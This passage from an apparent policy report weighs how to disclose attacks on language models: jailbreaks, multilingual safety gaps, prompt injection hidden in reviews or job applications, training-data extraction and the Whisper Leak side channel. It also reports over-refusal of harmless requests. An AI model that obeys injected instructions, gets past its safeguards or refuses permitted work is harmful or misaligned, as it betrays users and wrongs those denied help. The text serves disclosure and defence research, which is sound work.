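
Published findings could also serve as evidence in court. If someone sues a company over harm its chatbot caused, the judge may need to know whether the company could have foreseen the failure. A dated public paper is better evidence of this than a report that only the developer has seen. The risk of such a lawsuit might make companies more careful before deploying a model.

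However, buyers and courts need reliable findings, and outsiders often cannot check them. After a researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the examples had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information from public sources, as Eduard Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek. Only Anthropic had the usage records that could show where the examples came from, and it was not neutral.

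Regulators can misjudge a finding as well. On 12 June 2026, the US government restricted foreigners' access to Fable 5, released three days earlier, and to Mythos 5, its less restricted version. Officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the one working exploit in the report. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. It also interrupted harmless programming work more often than before.

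If Anthropic's account is right, the public lost a useful product for more than two weeks over a minor weakness. Anthropic blamed the lack of an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is, and has since published a draft scale for cybersecurity. The scale scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could learn of it. On the last measure, a public jailbreak gets the full score, while one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential gets zero. Publishing a jailbreak can therefore raise its severity rating, even though most buyers would also learn of it through publication.

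## Who bears the harm and who gains

A fix may not protect everyone. In the earlier invented example, immediate publication did less harm than silence because it led to a fix. Suppose the fix doesn't work in the language of 5% of users, and that attackers target these users as often as everyone else. Publication then exposes them to 40 new attackers without protecting them.

The first two columns of figures show the harm if every user were in the same position. The last column shows the average harm when the fix works for 95% of users.

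| What the researcher does | Fix works | Fix misses the language | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Publishes at once | 420 | 1,500 | 474 |
| Tells the developer, publishes after the fix | 300 | 1,380 | 354 |
| Tells the developer, never publishes | 252 | 900 | 284 |

Publishing at once nearly halves the average harm, since 0.95 × 420 + 0.05 × 1,500 = 474. But the group's harm rises from 900 to 1,500, and 5% of users suffer about 16% of the total harm. Anyone who looked only at the average would prefer publication to silence unless the fix missed more than 44% of users. Waiting for the fix hardly helps the group, because the fix doesn't work for them. They avoid the extra harm only if the researcher never publishes.

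In the example, attackers who exploit the language the fix missed hurt the people who speak it. This is true of a scam in that language, but not of most jailbreaks, because a criminal who gets help in one language can use that help against speakers of any other. If every attacker could switch to the missed language, the fix would protect nobody, and publication would raise the harm to 1,500 for all users.

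### Languages that a fix can miss

Lent and colleagues worry that poor language technology, which used to hurt mainly the people who spoke the language, now has weaknesses that attackers can use against everyone. Almost all the papers in their survey tested English. The researchers also cite newer work in which multilingual models were easier to attack than English-only ones, through both data reconstruction and backdoors.

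They also argue that speakers of low-resource languages, which have little text and few tools for training and testing models, have more to lose. These languages are often spoken in poorer countries, and some communities are struggling to keep their languages alive.

These arguments lead to different conclusions about who suffers. If a gap in Swahili lets criminals get help with attacks on anybody, the harm is widely spread and the developer has a strong reason to close the gap. If the gap mostly exposes Swahili speakers to harm, a developer with few paying customers among them may be slow to close it. The claim that marginalised communities will suffer most depends on gaps that expose the speakers themselves, but much of the research that Lent and colleagues cite concerns attackers who use a language to get past the model's safeguards.

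When a paper tests attacks only in English, attackers get no ready-made attack in other languages, such as Hausa, but the developer also has no reason to check whether the fix works in those languages.

### How large the gaps are now

According to the review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), Yong and colleagues showed in 2023 that GPT-4's safeguards failed far more often in low-resource languages than in widely used ones. Newer measurements are less consistent.

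*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, most of them recent, with harmful requests in ten languages. The models gave unsafe answers 24.5% of the time in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, compared with 22.2% in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese. The gap was less than half a percentage point for GPT-5.2 and two Claude models. It was 2.8 points for Gemini 3 Pro, although the paper's summary puts every frontier model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google within one point.

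Some open-weight models had much larger gaps, at 8.8 points for Mistral Large 3, 9.4 for a small EXAONE model and 17.4 for the small Llama 3.1. The paper's significance tests are hard to interpret, because they mark a gap of 1.5 points for one model as significant but not Llama's 17.4. Still, the sizes of the gaps suggest the problem has shrunk most in the leading closed models and remains in some open-weight ones.

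A model with a small gap fails about equally often in both groups of languages, which doesn't make it safe. Some models even fail most often in English. This was true of 22 of the 61 combinations of model and settings in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026), which collected 1.9 million responses. But 16 of the 22 were versions of Grok, so this is mostly a finding about one family of models. OpenAI's GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. The models were also less consistent in low-resource languages, which helps an attacker who repeats a request.

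A model may seem safe in a language only because it writes that language badly. Zhang and colleagues tested Grok for this and found that poor fluency explained very little. Fluency mattered more in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), which excluded a test that asked for song lyrics because the small Llama 3.1 could not write fluent lyrics in Yoruba. On the remaining requests, the model gave unsafe answers to none of the 75 in English and 35 of the 375 in five other languages.

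Jailbreaks can also become less effective when translated. In Lee and colleagues' main experiment, which used jailbreaks, answers to harmful requests in Korean scored about 10 points lower for harm, on a 100-point scale, than answers to the English versions. When the team made the same requests without the jailbreaks, the difference was small in closed models, and in open-source models the Korean answers scored higher for harm. Part of Korean's apparent safety therefore came from how people had written the jailbreaks.

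The languages with the worst results also tend to have the least evidence. In *LSR* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with about two million speakers. But *LSR* tested only 14 requests per language, so the difference between Yoruba and Igala is about three refusals. None of these studies tested models released in the second half of 2026.

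Developers already know that safety training can weaken outside English, particularly in low-resource languages. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns of this in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). Another paper making the same general point would teach developers little. They would learn more from a careful test in a language that nobody has examined, but that test could also show attackers where to look.

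### The cost of the fix

Many fixes now rely on classifiers, which may work better in some languages than others. In *UbuntuGuard* (2026), which tested safety filters on African languages, every family of filters scored best in English. A developer may also believe it has tested a language that it has barely tested. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) audited datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French, and found that claims of multilingual coverage often did not hold for individual languages.

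A fix can hurt a group even when it works in their language, because models become less useful when they refuse or hedge too much. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) measured this for four open-weight models in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. They compared each model with a version that had lost its tendency to refuse. Both versions responded to harmless questions that sounded risky, and another model judged which response was more helpful. The "safety cost" for a language is the share of comparisons that the version without refusals won. If it won 60% of them in Korean and 50% in English, for example, the safety cost would be 10 percentage points higher for Korean speakers.

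Speakers of most of the other languages lost more usable information to safety training than English speakers did, and many also had weaker protection against harmful requests. Yoon and colleagues call this a "double penalty". Chinese speakers got nearly the same protection as English speakers but lost more usable information in most of the models. Some groups seemed to lose very little with Qwen3 only because its safeguards often failed to respond in their languages. Refusals explained only part of the loss. Even when the versions with and without safety training both answered, the one with it often gave less usable information.

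The judge was a language model, and another model translated the questions, so errors by either could affect the size of the differences. The study measured the effects of safety training as a whole, not of repairs made after a published attack. But if those repairs have similar effects, the invented example understates the harm to some groups, because it counts harm from attacks but not from a worse product.

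*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested models in 12 South Asian languages spoken by more than 1.2 billion people. Some models refused harmless requests in low-resource scripts, while others gave unsafe answers. The models' safety judgements agreed across languages for only 12.8% of prompts. If a prompt counts as consistent only when all 12 languages agree, one odd result is enough to exclude it, so the figure probably makes the models look more erratic than they are.

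### Hate speech and harassment

A higher rate of unsafe answers in a laboratory shows that people may be exposed to harm, but not that anyone has harmed them. As evidence that people already exploit weak language technology, Lent and colleagues cite a study of YouTube, *I Searched for a Religious Song in Amharic and Got Sexual Content* (Nigatu and Raji, 2024). Nigatu and Raji interviewed 15 women who spoke Amharic, an Ethiopian language with more than 25 million native speakers, and collected search results for ordinary terms, such as the names of children's programmes. Of the 31 searches written in the Ethiopian script, 17 returned sexual videos that broke YouTube's rules, and one returned 12 of them in its first 50 results.

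The channels behind these videos used several tricks to avoid moderation, including harmless English descriptions that hid explicit Amharic content. Some videos showed real abuse, including one that a migrant worker had secretly filmed of her employer assaulting her. Several women had reported videos and received no answer, and two said they had lost hope after repeated attempts.

This is direct evidence of harm to people who speak a poorly served language. Nigatu and Raji did not try to measure how common such videos were or compare Amharic with other languages, and the women they interviewed were unusually well educated, so their study can't show that Amharic speakers fare worse than others. The study also did not involve a published attack or a chatbot.

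People have also used Amharic text to get hateful or insulting messages past moderation in discussions held in European languages. *Hidden hate* (2025), by the extremism research group ISD, describes 134 such comments on TikTok from May to August 2024. The hate most often targeted ethnic, racial and national groups, followed by Muslims, Jews and Christians. ISD reported 16 of the worst comments to TikTok, which agreed to act on five. The comments TikTok decided to leave up included five that explicitly called for genocide.

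In this case, Lent and colleagues were right about the weakest link, because a gap in one language exposed people who don't speak it. The sample is small and exploratory, and ISD thought only a few users were involved. A platform could stop the trick by treating all Amharic text as suspicious, but that would also silence many Amharic speakers who had done nothing wrong.

The evidence on hate and harassment written by models is weaker. Lent and colleagues name hate speech against marginalised groups as a likely misuse of language models but do not count cases. Hughes and colleagues found a trade in fake nude pictures on criminal forums, but that trade involves images rather than text.

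None of these studies connects the harm to published attack research. According to ISD, TikTok users taught one another the trick in comment sections. The creators on YouTube could also see what moderators missed. Measured evidence shows that gaps between languages exist and that people exploit them, but the claim that attack papers make this worse for marginalised groups is still only an argument. Researchers could test it by tracking abuse after an attack is published and comparing languages that the fix covered with languages that it missed.

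### Whether to ask the community

Testing more languages is the obvious response to these gaps, but it raises the question of who should agree to the tests. Security researchers normally ask permission before they test a system on someone else's computers, but not before they attack a copy on their own computers. By contrast, researchers who work on low-resource languages increasingly seek the consent of the communities that speak them, because they think speakers should have a say in how others use their language.

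The two customs conflict when someone downloads a model and attacks it in a minority language. Lent and colleagues describe the dilemma without resolving it. Researchers who go ahead without asking may treat the language as just a testing tool and alienate the people they want to protect. If they wait for consent, attackers may find the weakness first.

Lent and colleagues counted only one paper on a truly low-resource language among the 80 papers they reviewed. In that 2023 paper, Cao and colleagues used adversarial examples in Tibetan to attack CINO, a model for several languages spoken in China. They wanted to draw attention to the poor security of minority languages. Tibetan has about six million speakers, who are trying to revive it in a tense political situation. Lent and colleagues do not say whether Cao's team asked for anyone's consent.

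There is a good case for the study. If nobody tests the model in Tibetan, developers have little reason to improve it, and Tibetan speakers may rely on a model that breaks easily. But a paper also gives attackers a method, perhaps before any defence exists, and Tibetan speakers bear the risk even if they have never heard of the paper.

Consent is hard to obtain in a case like this because no single person can agree on behalf of six million, whereas a patient in a medical experiment agrees only for themselves. Members of a community may disagree, and where politics are tense, they may most need protection from the officials who claim to speak for them. Consulting several groups of speakers could reveal dangers that the researchers had missed, though it would not amount to consent from everyone.

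Testing is also less risky than publishing. A team could test a model privately and warn its developer while it asks speakers about publication. In the example at the start of this section, a private report leaves the missed group no worse off than if the team had said nothing. People may still object to outsiders using their language, even if the results stay private, but private reporting weakens the argument that there is no time to ask.

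Researchers can also support defences without publishing a new attack. *A Multi-Task Benchmark for Abusive Language Detection in Low-Resource Settings* (Gaim, Song and colleagues, 2025) provides 13,717 YouTube comments in Tigrinya, another language of the region, that human readers labelled for abuse. Developers can use such data to build and test moderation tools.

### When the attacker is protecting someone

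Whether a better defence benefits the public depends on who is using the model and for what. A government could use a model like CINO to find and delete Tibetan posts it dislikes. An attack that made the model misclassify those posts would protect their writers, while a more robust model would help the government censor them.

Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020) argue in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* that face recognition software can't distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber, and treats both as attackers. They describe three attacks that could serve good ends. People could find out whether a company had trained its software on their photographs, which might help them sue. Photographers could alter pictures of a demonstration so that software could not detect the faces. Outsiders could copy a lender's secret model to check whether it based decisions on race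 or gender.

Defences against these attacks would therefore take something away from people with little power, so research that helps defenders can add to the harm. A paper that helps the police identify peaceful protesters does this, even though the police are the defenders in the technical sense.

However, publishing a protective attack could also leave the people it protects worse off. Albert and colleagues imagine protesters who cover their faces and a state that improves its software in response. Each side adapts until the state turns to iris scans or recognises people by how they walk, and protesters might end up under more intrusive surveillance than at the start. They admit that the example may seem far-fetched. They propose that companies refuse to strengthen systems for customers likely to abuse them, but concede that voluntary rules have done little to stop abuses of commercial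 spyware.

In *Adversarial for Good?*, Albert, Delano and colleagues (2021) examined whether researchers consider such uses. They read the 88 social impact statements in papers about attacks and defences at NeurIPS 2020, a leading machine learning conference. In 62 of them, the researchers treated resistance to attack as good in itself, whatever the system was for. In 38 they assumed that attackers were bad and defenders good, in eight they rejected that view, and in the other 42 their view was unclear. The conference required these statements, so they may not reflect everything the researchers believed. Still, few of the researchers seem to have asked who might need protection from the system they were securing.

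Neither paper measures how many people such attacks have protected. A later proposal, *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023), adds the condition that a beneficial attack must not introduce new kinds of harm to society. That condition is harder to meet when attacking language models than when attacking face recognition. Someone who hides their own face usually puts few others at risk, but a published method for defeating a language model may work for anyone and for any purpose.

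The argument carries over best to models that censor or moderate text. Nigatu and Raji point out that people who have done nothing wrong already alter their spelling to get around excessive moderation. Abusers do the same, so publishing a way past a filter helps both groups. Publication is easier to defend when the filter is used for censorship than when it protects people from threats, but the same filter often does both.

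Data reconstruction could help writers discover whether a company had trained a model on their work without permission, but for that they only need a method that confirms whether a known text was in the training data. A method that recovers unknown text could expose the private messages of people who never agreed to the investigation, so helping writers doesn't justify publishing it.

The case for jailbreaks is weaker. Some users have fair complaints, including people who get worse answers because they don't write in English. But a jailbreak that overcomes an unreasonable refusal may also overcome a reasonable one and harm someone else. These users would gain more from research that documents unfair refusals, which developers can correct without weakening other safeguards.

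Prompt injection seldom protects anyone from a more powerful party, because its usual victim is the model's user. A possible exception is a job applicant who hides instructions in an application because an employer's model screens people unfairly. The applicant may be judged more fairly as a result, but this would disadvantage other applicants, who face the same model and don't know the trick.

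## Telling the developer before publishing

In the earlier invented example, warning the developer first usually did less harm than publishing at once. But in that example, the researcher knew whom to warn, somebody read the warning and a fix followed. Researchers who attack language models can't count on any of this.

Besides the 60 to 90 days' notice, Lent and colleagues want researchers to say in the paper that they warned the affected companies. For open-weight models, they want researchers to try their best to contact whoever released the model or the website that hosts it. If researchers can't reach those responsible, Lent and colleagues say they should try others affected by the flaw, decide whether to publish at all, and explain their reasoning in the paper.

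### Whom to tell and what to send

The obvious first contact is the company that trained the model. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined how 264 companies that sell AI products handle reports of flaws. It found no reporting channel at 36% of them, and only 18% mentioned AI in their disclosure policies. Among companies that develop models, only 8% lacked a channel.

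Many policies exclude the flaws that attack researchers find. Only three of the 11 companies that mention jailbreaks accept reports of them, while 10 of the 14 that mention prompt injections accept reports of those. Google explained that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. A company that excludes a flaw from its bounty programme, which pays people for reports, may still want to hear about it. Eight companies, including OpenAI and GitHub, have a separate, unpaid channel for reporting AI problems.

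A firm that builds a product on another company's model may be unable to fix a flaw in that model. Suppose a travel agency's chatbot follows instructions hidden in hotel reviews. The agency can stop the chatbot from making bookings, but only the model's developer can train the model to resist such instructions. The researcher should therefore warn both, if they can find out whose model the agency uses.

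The same flaw often affects several developers' models. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors. A researcher who wants to warn every affected developer must therefore fill in several forms, which range from seven to 53 questions. Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports.

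In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) recommend that a report identify the system, give the time of the test, describe the flaw and explain how to reproduce it. It should also name the company policy that the model's behaviour violates and estimate how often the bad output appears. The estimate matters because a model can respond differently to the same request, so a developer who tries it once may see nothing wrong. Developers also need to know the model's exact version and the product through which the researcher used it.

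The researcher should add a planned publication date even if the form has no field for one. Developers and coordinators told the *FLARE-AI* team that they need to know whether a flaw is already public, or soon will be, to decide what to handle first. Only Google and CERT, the coordination centre, ask about this on their forms.

Some evidence should not go into the report. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) say in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that if a flaw exposes other people's private data, the researcher should stop testing, report the flaw immediately and delete all copies of the data. Possessing or sending sexual images of children can be a crime even when they are evidence of a flaw. *FLARE-AI* directs people who find such images to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting a normal report.

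### When nobody can fix the flaw

Lent and colleagues acknowledge that coordinated disclosure is harder for models than for ordinary software. A developer may have no simple patch. They give the example of LAION-5B, a large collection of images and captions in which researchers found child sexual abuse material. Its creators took it offline, but this didn't change the models others had already trained on it. Each model's provider had to decide whether to retrain it or accept the risk.

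An open-weight model may have no active maintainer. Lent and colleagues suggest emailing the people who wrote the paper about the model, or opening an issue on the site that hosts it, such as GitHub or Hugging Face. But anyone can usually read such an issue, so describing the flaw there would publish it. It is safer to use the issue only to ask for a private contact.

The number of developers to warn is another obstacle. Researchers gain credit for testing an attack on as many models as possible, and a computer can run most of those tests, but each warning requires personal correspondence. *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* (2023) showed that outsiders could discover the settings a company uses to choose words when its model writes. The researchers tested this only on their own systems. They considered the companies at risk too numerous to contact, so their only warning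 was the published paper, which also proposed a countermeasure.

This was a reasonable decision for a flaw that mainly threatened trade secrets, but the large number of companies was a poor reason not to contact any of them. The researchers could have told a few of the largest or asked a computer emergency response team (CERT) for help. Lent and colleagues recommend contacting a CERT or another trusted group when there is no obvious recipient and attackers are likely to use the flaw. A CERT may also get an answer from a developer that ignored the researcher.

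Waiting for a fix that will never come means staying silent, so the decision to publish depends on whether people can protect themselves once they know about the flaw. Lent and colleagues borrow a thought experiment about a flawed medical implant whose manufacturer has gone out of business. Telling patients would let them decide what to do about the implant, but it would also frighten them, and attackers could read the same warning. The decision is usually easier for language models, because a firm can switch models more easily than a patient can replace an implant.

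### Three reports that led to changes

In three well-documented cases, researchers warned developers privately and some or all of the developers acted before publication.

| What leaked | Developers warned | Developers made changes | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text from ChatGPT | 30 August 2023 | Before publication | 28 November 2023 |
| Part of OpenAI and Google models | December 2023 | By 3 March 2024 | March 2024 |
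| Topics of encrypted chats | From June 2025 | By November 2025, at some companies | November 2025 |

The first case concerned text that ChatGPT had memorised during training, including a real email address and telephone number. In the post *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the researchers reported that they had recovered several megabytes of such text for about $200. One of them noticed ChatGPT behaving oddly on 11 July 2023, and the team confirmed on 31 July that the text came from existing documents. The team sent OpenAI a draft of the paper a month later, and also sent early drafts to the makers of the five open models it had studied.

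When a reporter tried the attack after publication, ChatGPT refused, according to 404 Media's *Google Researchers' Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*. But The Decoder's reporter apparently still had some success with an OpenAI model in Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data*. A fix to one product may not reach the same developer's models elsewhere. The researchers also warned that blocking their particular attack would not remove the memorised text, which someone might recover another way.

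In the second case, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the last layer of two older OpenAI models for less than $20 (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024). The layer is a small part of the numbers that make up a model, so the leak threatened the company's secrets more than its users. The team got OpenAI's permission before extracting the layers, checked the results with the company and then deleted the data. It also warned every vulnerable service it knew of, and several others in case a variant of the attack worked on them.

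According to the team's blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Google and OpenAI both restricted how customers could query their models, Google after the 90-day waiting period and OpenAI shortly afterwards, on 3 March. The restrictions made the attack much more expensive but not impossible. The researchers had also worked out the size of a newer OpenAI model, but they kept it out of the paper as part of their agreement with the company.

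The third case put ordinary users at risk. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or reported that someone who could observe a person's encrypted internet traffic, such as an internet provider or somebody on the same wireless network, could often tell whether that person was asking a chatbot about a particular topic. They demonstrated the leak on 28 models from major providers. The observer could not read the conversation, but an oppressive government might only want to know who was asking about protests or elections.

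Projecting from limited test data, Microsoft estimated that, for many of the models, an observer could pick out between 5% and 50% of the conversations on a chosen topic without any false alarms. The estimate led OpenAI to add random text of varying length to its responses, and Microsoft did the same on Azure. Microsoft's tests of the Azure change suggested that the attack was no longer a practical risk there. Mistral and xAI also introduced protections.

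Other providers declined to act or did not respond, according to CyberInsider's *Microsoft warns of Whisper Leak side channel on encrypted LLM traffic*. The researchers withheld their full results and code for about five months, then published them anyway. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reported no sign that anyone had used the attack. Publication at least allowed customers of the unprotected services to take precautions. Microsoft advised people to avoid highly sensitive topics on untrusted networks, or to use a VPN, which adds another layer of encryption.

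All three teams included people at large technology companies, and one member of Carlini's team worked at OpenAI. A student without such contacts may find it much harder to get an answer. Piao and colleagues cite an earlier case in which Boucher and others reported a flaw in several companies' commercial language systems. Boucher's team received little response, and most of the companies did not fix the flaw at the time. Warnings can work, but we can't infer from these three successes how often they do.

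### The case against waiting

Until the developer acts on a private report, it protects nobody, because attackers who already know about the flaw can keep using it and users who don't know about it take no precautions. Someone planning a protest could have used a VPN from June 2025 if they had heard about Whisper Leak then. The wait was especially hard to justify for customers of providers that never fixed the flaw.

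Developers may also stall, because repairs cost money and a flaw customers don't know about doesn't reduce sales. Software vendors release patches sooner once a flaw is public, as an earlier section showed.

These arguments are strong when attackers probably know the flaw already or users can protect themselves. Neither was true of the ChatGPT leak in 2023. As far as the researchers could tell, nobody else had noticed it, even though people had probably used ChatGPT for more than a billion hours. The people whose details were in the training text could not remove them, so publishing immediately would mostly have helped anyone who wanted to extract more.

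A fixed deadline is a sensible compromise, because the developer gets time to act but can't keep the flaw secret indefinitely. The researcher can extend the deadline if the developer is clearly working on a fix. If the developer does nothing, or says no fix is possible, waiting longer achieves little.

### Transluce's policy

Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated 27 August 2026, sets such a deadline for only some flaws. Transluce, a non-profit that tests AI systems, divides its findings into security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws.

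Transluce counts a problem as a security vulnerability only if it is reproducible, clearly defined and widely agreed to be undesirable. Malicious people must also be able to gain meaningful help from it and cause concrete harm in the near future, and there must be a specific technical fix that the developer could feasibly make. Most security vulnerabilities are ordinary software flaws, but Transluce also includes a few weaknesses in a model's safeguards, mainly universal jailbreaks and failures that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon.

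Transluce generally tells the developer about a security vulnerability before publishing. If the system is already available to the public, Transluce generally publishes within 60 days, unless both sides agree to wait longer and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. It may also warn other developers whose models could have the same vulnerability.

Transluce mostly studies behavioural flaws, including flattery, deception, hate speech and bad responses to people with mental health problems. It decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether keeping the flaw secret would protect the public or leave people using an unsafe product.

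The distinction depends mainly on who would use the information. Criminals could immediately use a universal jailbreak to get help with many kinds of attack, and most users could do nothing to defend themselves, so secrecy while the developer fixes it protects people. But if a chatbot encourages a depressed user's delusions, there may be no attacker, and a criminal would gain little by reading about it. The user's family could use the information to choose another chatbot, so sixty days of silence would mostly protect the developer's reputation.

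The requirement for a fix is harder to apply to universal jailbreaks because developers can usually block a particular jailbreak but can't remove the weakness that makes jailbreaks possible. If a fix had to remove that weakness, almost no jailbreak would count as a security vulnerability. Transluce's definition makes more sense if blocking the reported jailbreak counts as a fix, since this still gives the developer something useful to do before publication.

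The policy lets Transluce withhold information that would foreseeably do more harm than good, such as details that would help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Transluce is particularly cautious about open-weight models. It may also keep some test attacks secret so that it can later check whether the developer has fixed the whole problem or only blocked the published examples.

Transluce may also publish without notice if a developer has repeatedly retaliated against researchers, or if its disclosure policy doesn't offer safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. This gives developers a reason to treat researchers fairly, and it protects Transluce from threats before publication. But sudden publication most exposes the developer's users, who had no part in the retaliation. A warning through a response team could protect them without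 revealing who found the flaw.

### What deters researchers from reporting

Researchers often have to break a company's rules to find a flaw. Longpre and colleagues (2024) found that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and other developers prohibited much of the research that had exposed weaknesses in their models. The terms were meant to stop criminals, but they also allowed companies to close a researcher's account or take legal action. A researcher who reported a flaw could therefore be admitting to a violation.

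Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing images, and the artist lost hundreds of dollars in fees. A suspension can also end a researcher's other projects, many of which depend on the same account.

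Fear of this may change what people study and whom they tell. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who chose to test less dangerous attacks, or shared their findings only with close contacts. These accounts come from informal conversations with people who do this work, so they leave out anyone who was too worried to start and can't show how common the problem is.

The legal risk in the United States comes mainly from two laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows companies to sue people who access a computer without permission, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts bypassing technical protections on copyrighted work. It is unclear how either applies to someone who only types unusual requests into a chatbot. Even a researcher who would win in court might be unable to afford the case.

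Confidentiality terms can prevent publication even when the company welcomes the report. A bounty programme may pay for a flaw, or give the researcher special access, on condition that the details stay secret. Ten of the companies that Piao and colleagues studied ran private programmes, whose scope only invited researchers could see. Transluce accepts that confidentiality agreements may sometimes prevent it from following its own policy. Carlini and colleagues lost little by withholding one model's size, but a clause with no end date would let a developer decide whether the public ever hears about a flaw. Researchers should read the terms before testing and ask for a date after which they may publish.

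### Legal protection and shared reporting

In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, is not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow the developer's disclosure rules. These rules usually require researchers to keep a flaw confidential for an agreed period, often 90 days. The second, a technical safe harbour, is to try not to suspend these researchers' accounts, and to restore any closed by mistake.

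Criminals could claim to be researchers, as some of the hackers in Google's reports did. Longpre and colleagues answer that the legal protection would depend on what people did, so anyone who misused a model or ignored the rules would lose it. Protecting accounts is harder, because a company has to decide whom to trust before it knows what they will do. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other independent organisations vouch for researchers, or that companies offer a transparent appeal after a suspension. They also want someone other than the company to judge good faith, since Meta and Anthropic reserved that decision for themselves at the time.

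OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model safety after reading an early draft, although the scope remained unclear. Other companies have been slower. By August 2025, Piao and colleagues found safe-harbour clauses in 67% of the 48 disclosure policies that mentioned AI and 18% of the other 120. That is about 54 of the 264 companies in the study, or roughly one in five. If the figures are still similar, Transluce's exception would allow it to publish flaws in most AI companies' products without warning them first, though the largest developers are more likely to offer protection.

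Longpre and Appel's 2025 post presented a wider proposal by 34 researchers. The researchers asked developers to pay for reports of safety problems as well as security flaws, and recommended a Disclosure Coordination Center that would receive standard reports and send them to everyone affected. The center would also set the waiting period for sensitive flaws and handle requests for more time. It would help most when a flaw affects many models, because without coordination the first developer to announce a fix could reveal the flaw in everyone else's products.

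*FLARE-AI* put part of this into practice in 2026 with a free online form that has six required questions and can send one report to dozens of developers, security agencies and databases. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT were among the organisations that helped develop it, and several participants have committed to connecting their own systems to it. Longpre and colleagues (2026) have not yet tested whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. The form does not store reports centrally, which makes it a less attractive target for thieves. Somebody still has to agree a publication date with all the recipients, and each additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

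Evaluators have begun to set rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1, requires organisations to publish a disclosure policy and follow it, and Transluce wrote its policy to meet that requirement. In July, NAAIMES (2026), a network of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union, published best practices for third-party evaluators and called the evaluators' work crucial to trusted adoption of AI.

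Governments still give researchers only limited legal protection. Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. As Lent and colleagues point out, this is a guideline rather than a law, so a later administration could withdraw it without Congress. It also doesn't stop a company from suing, and its definition of security research may not cover testing whether a chatbot produces hate speech.

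Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents to regulators, in some cases within two days, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. This reporting duty applies once something has gone wrong. Outside researchers usually find flaws before anyone is hurt, and they still depend largely on the developer's goodwill.

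## Choosing what to release, and how reviewers can test the choice

Warning the developer first affects when a flaw becomes public, but researchers must also decide how much of their work to publish. For example, a team can announce that a chatbot leaks private data but withhold the program that extracts it. Researchers need to decide separately on each artefact (anything they release with a finding), because different artefacts help different attackers and defenders.

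### From a bare finding to a ready tool

The least a team can publish is the finding, meaning which model fails, in what way and how often. It can also publish the method, which explains how the attack works, and the code that carries it out. It can release working prompts, the exact inputs that made a model fail, which anyone can copy into a chatbot. If it releases a ready-made tool, a beginner only has to choose a target.

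| What the team publishes | Skill an attacker still needs | Attackers who gain most | What other researchers lose if the team withholds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare finding | Enough to discover the attack | Experts, who learn where to look | Any knowledge of the flaw |
| Method | Enough to build the attack from a description | Good programmers who lacked the idea | The chance to judge or repeat the experiment |
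| Code | Enough to run and adapt a program | Weaker programmers | An exact repeat, and a way to find mistakes in the original |
| Working prompts | Almost none | Anyone with access to the model | A check on whether the attacks really worked and whether a fix stops them |
| Ready tool | Very little | Beginners, and criminals who sell services to them | A cheap way to test many models |

Defenders differ in skill too. A buyer can act on the finding alone by choosing another model. A large developer can usually rebuild an attack from the method, but a small firm that deploys someone else's model may need code or a ready tool to test its product.

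The ranking is only a rough guide to danger. Copying a jailbreak prompt takes less skill than running a tool, but developers often block a published prompt within days, and a tool can then search for a new one. On an open-weight model, the published prompt keeps working.

A tool can also become more dangerous after its release. Happe and Cito point out that an AI hacking agent grows more capable whenever someone improves the language model it runs on. Of the 54 papers they audited, only two acknowledged that better models would also make the agent easier to abuse.

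### Whether to release the code

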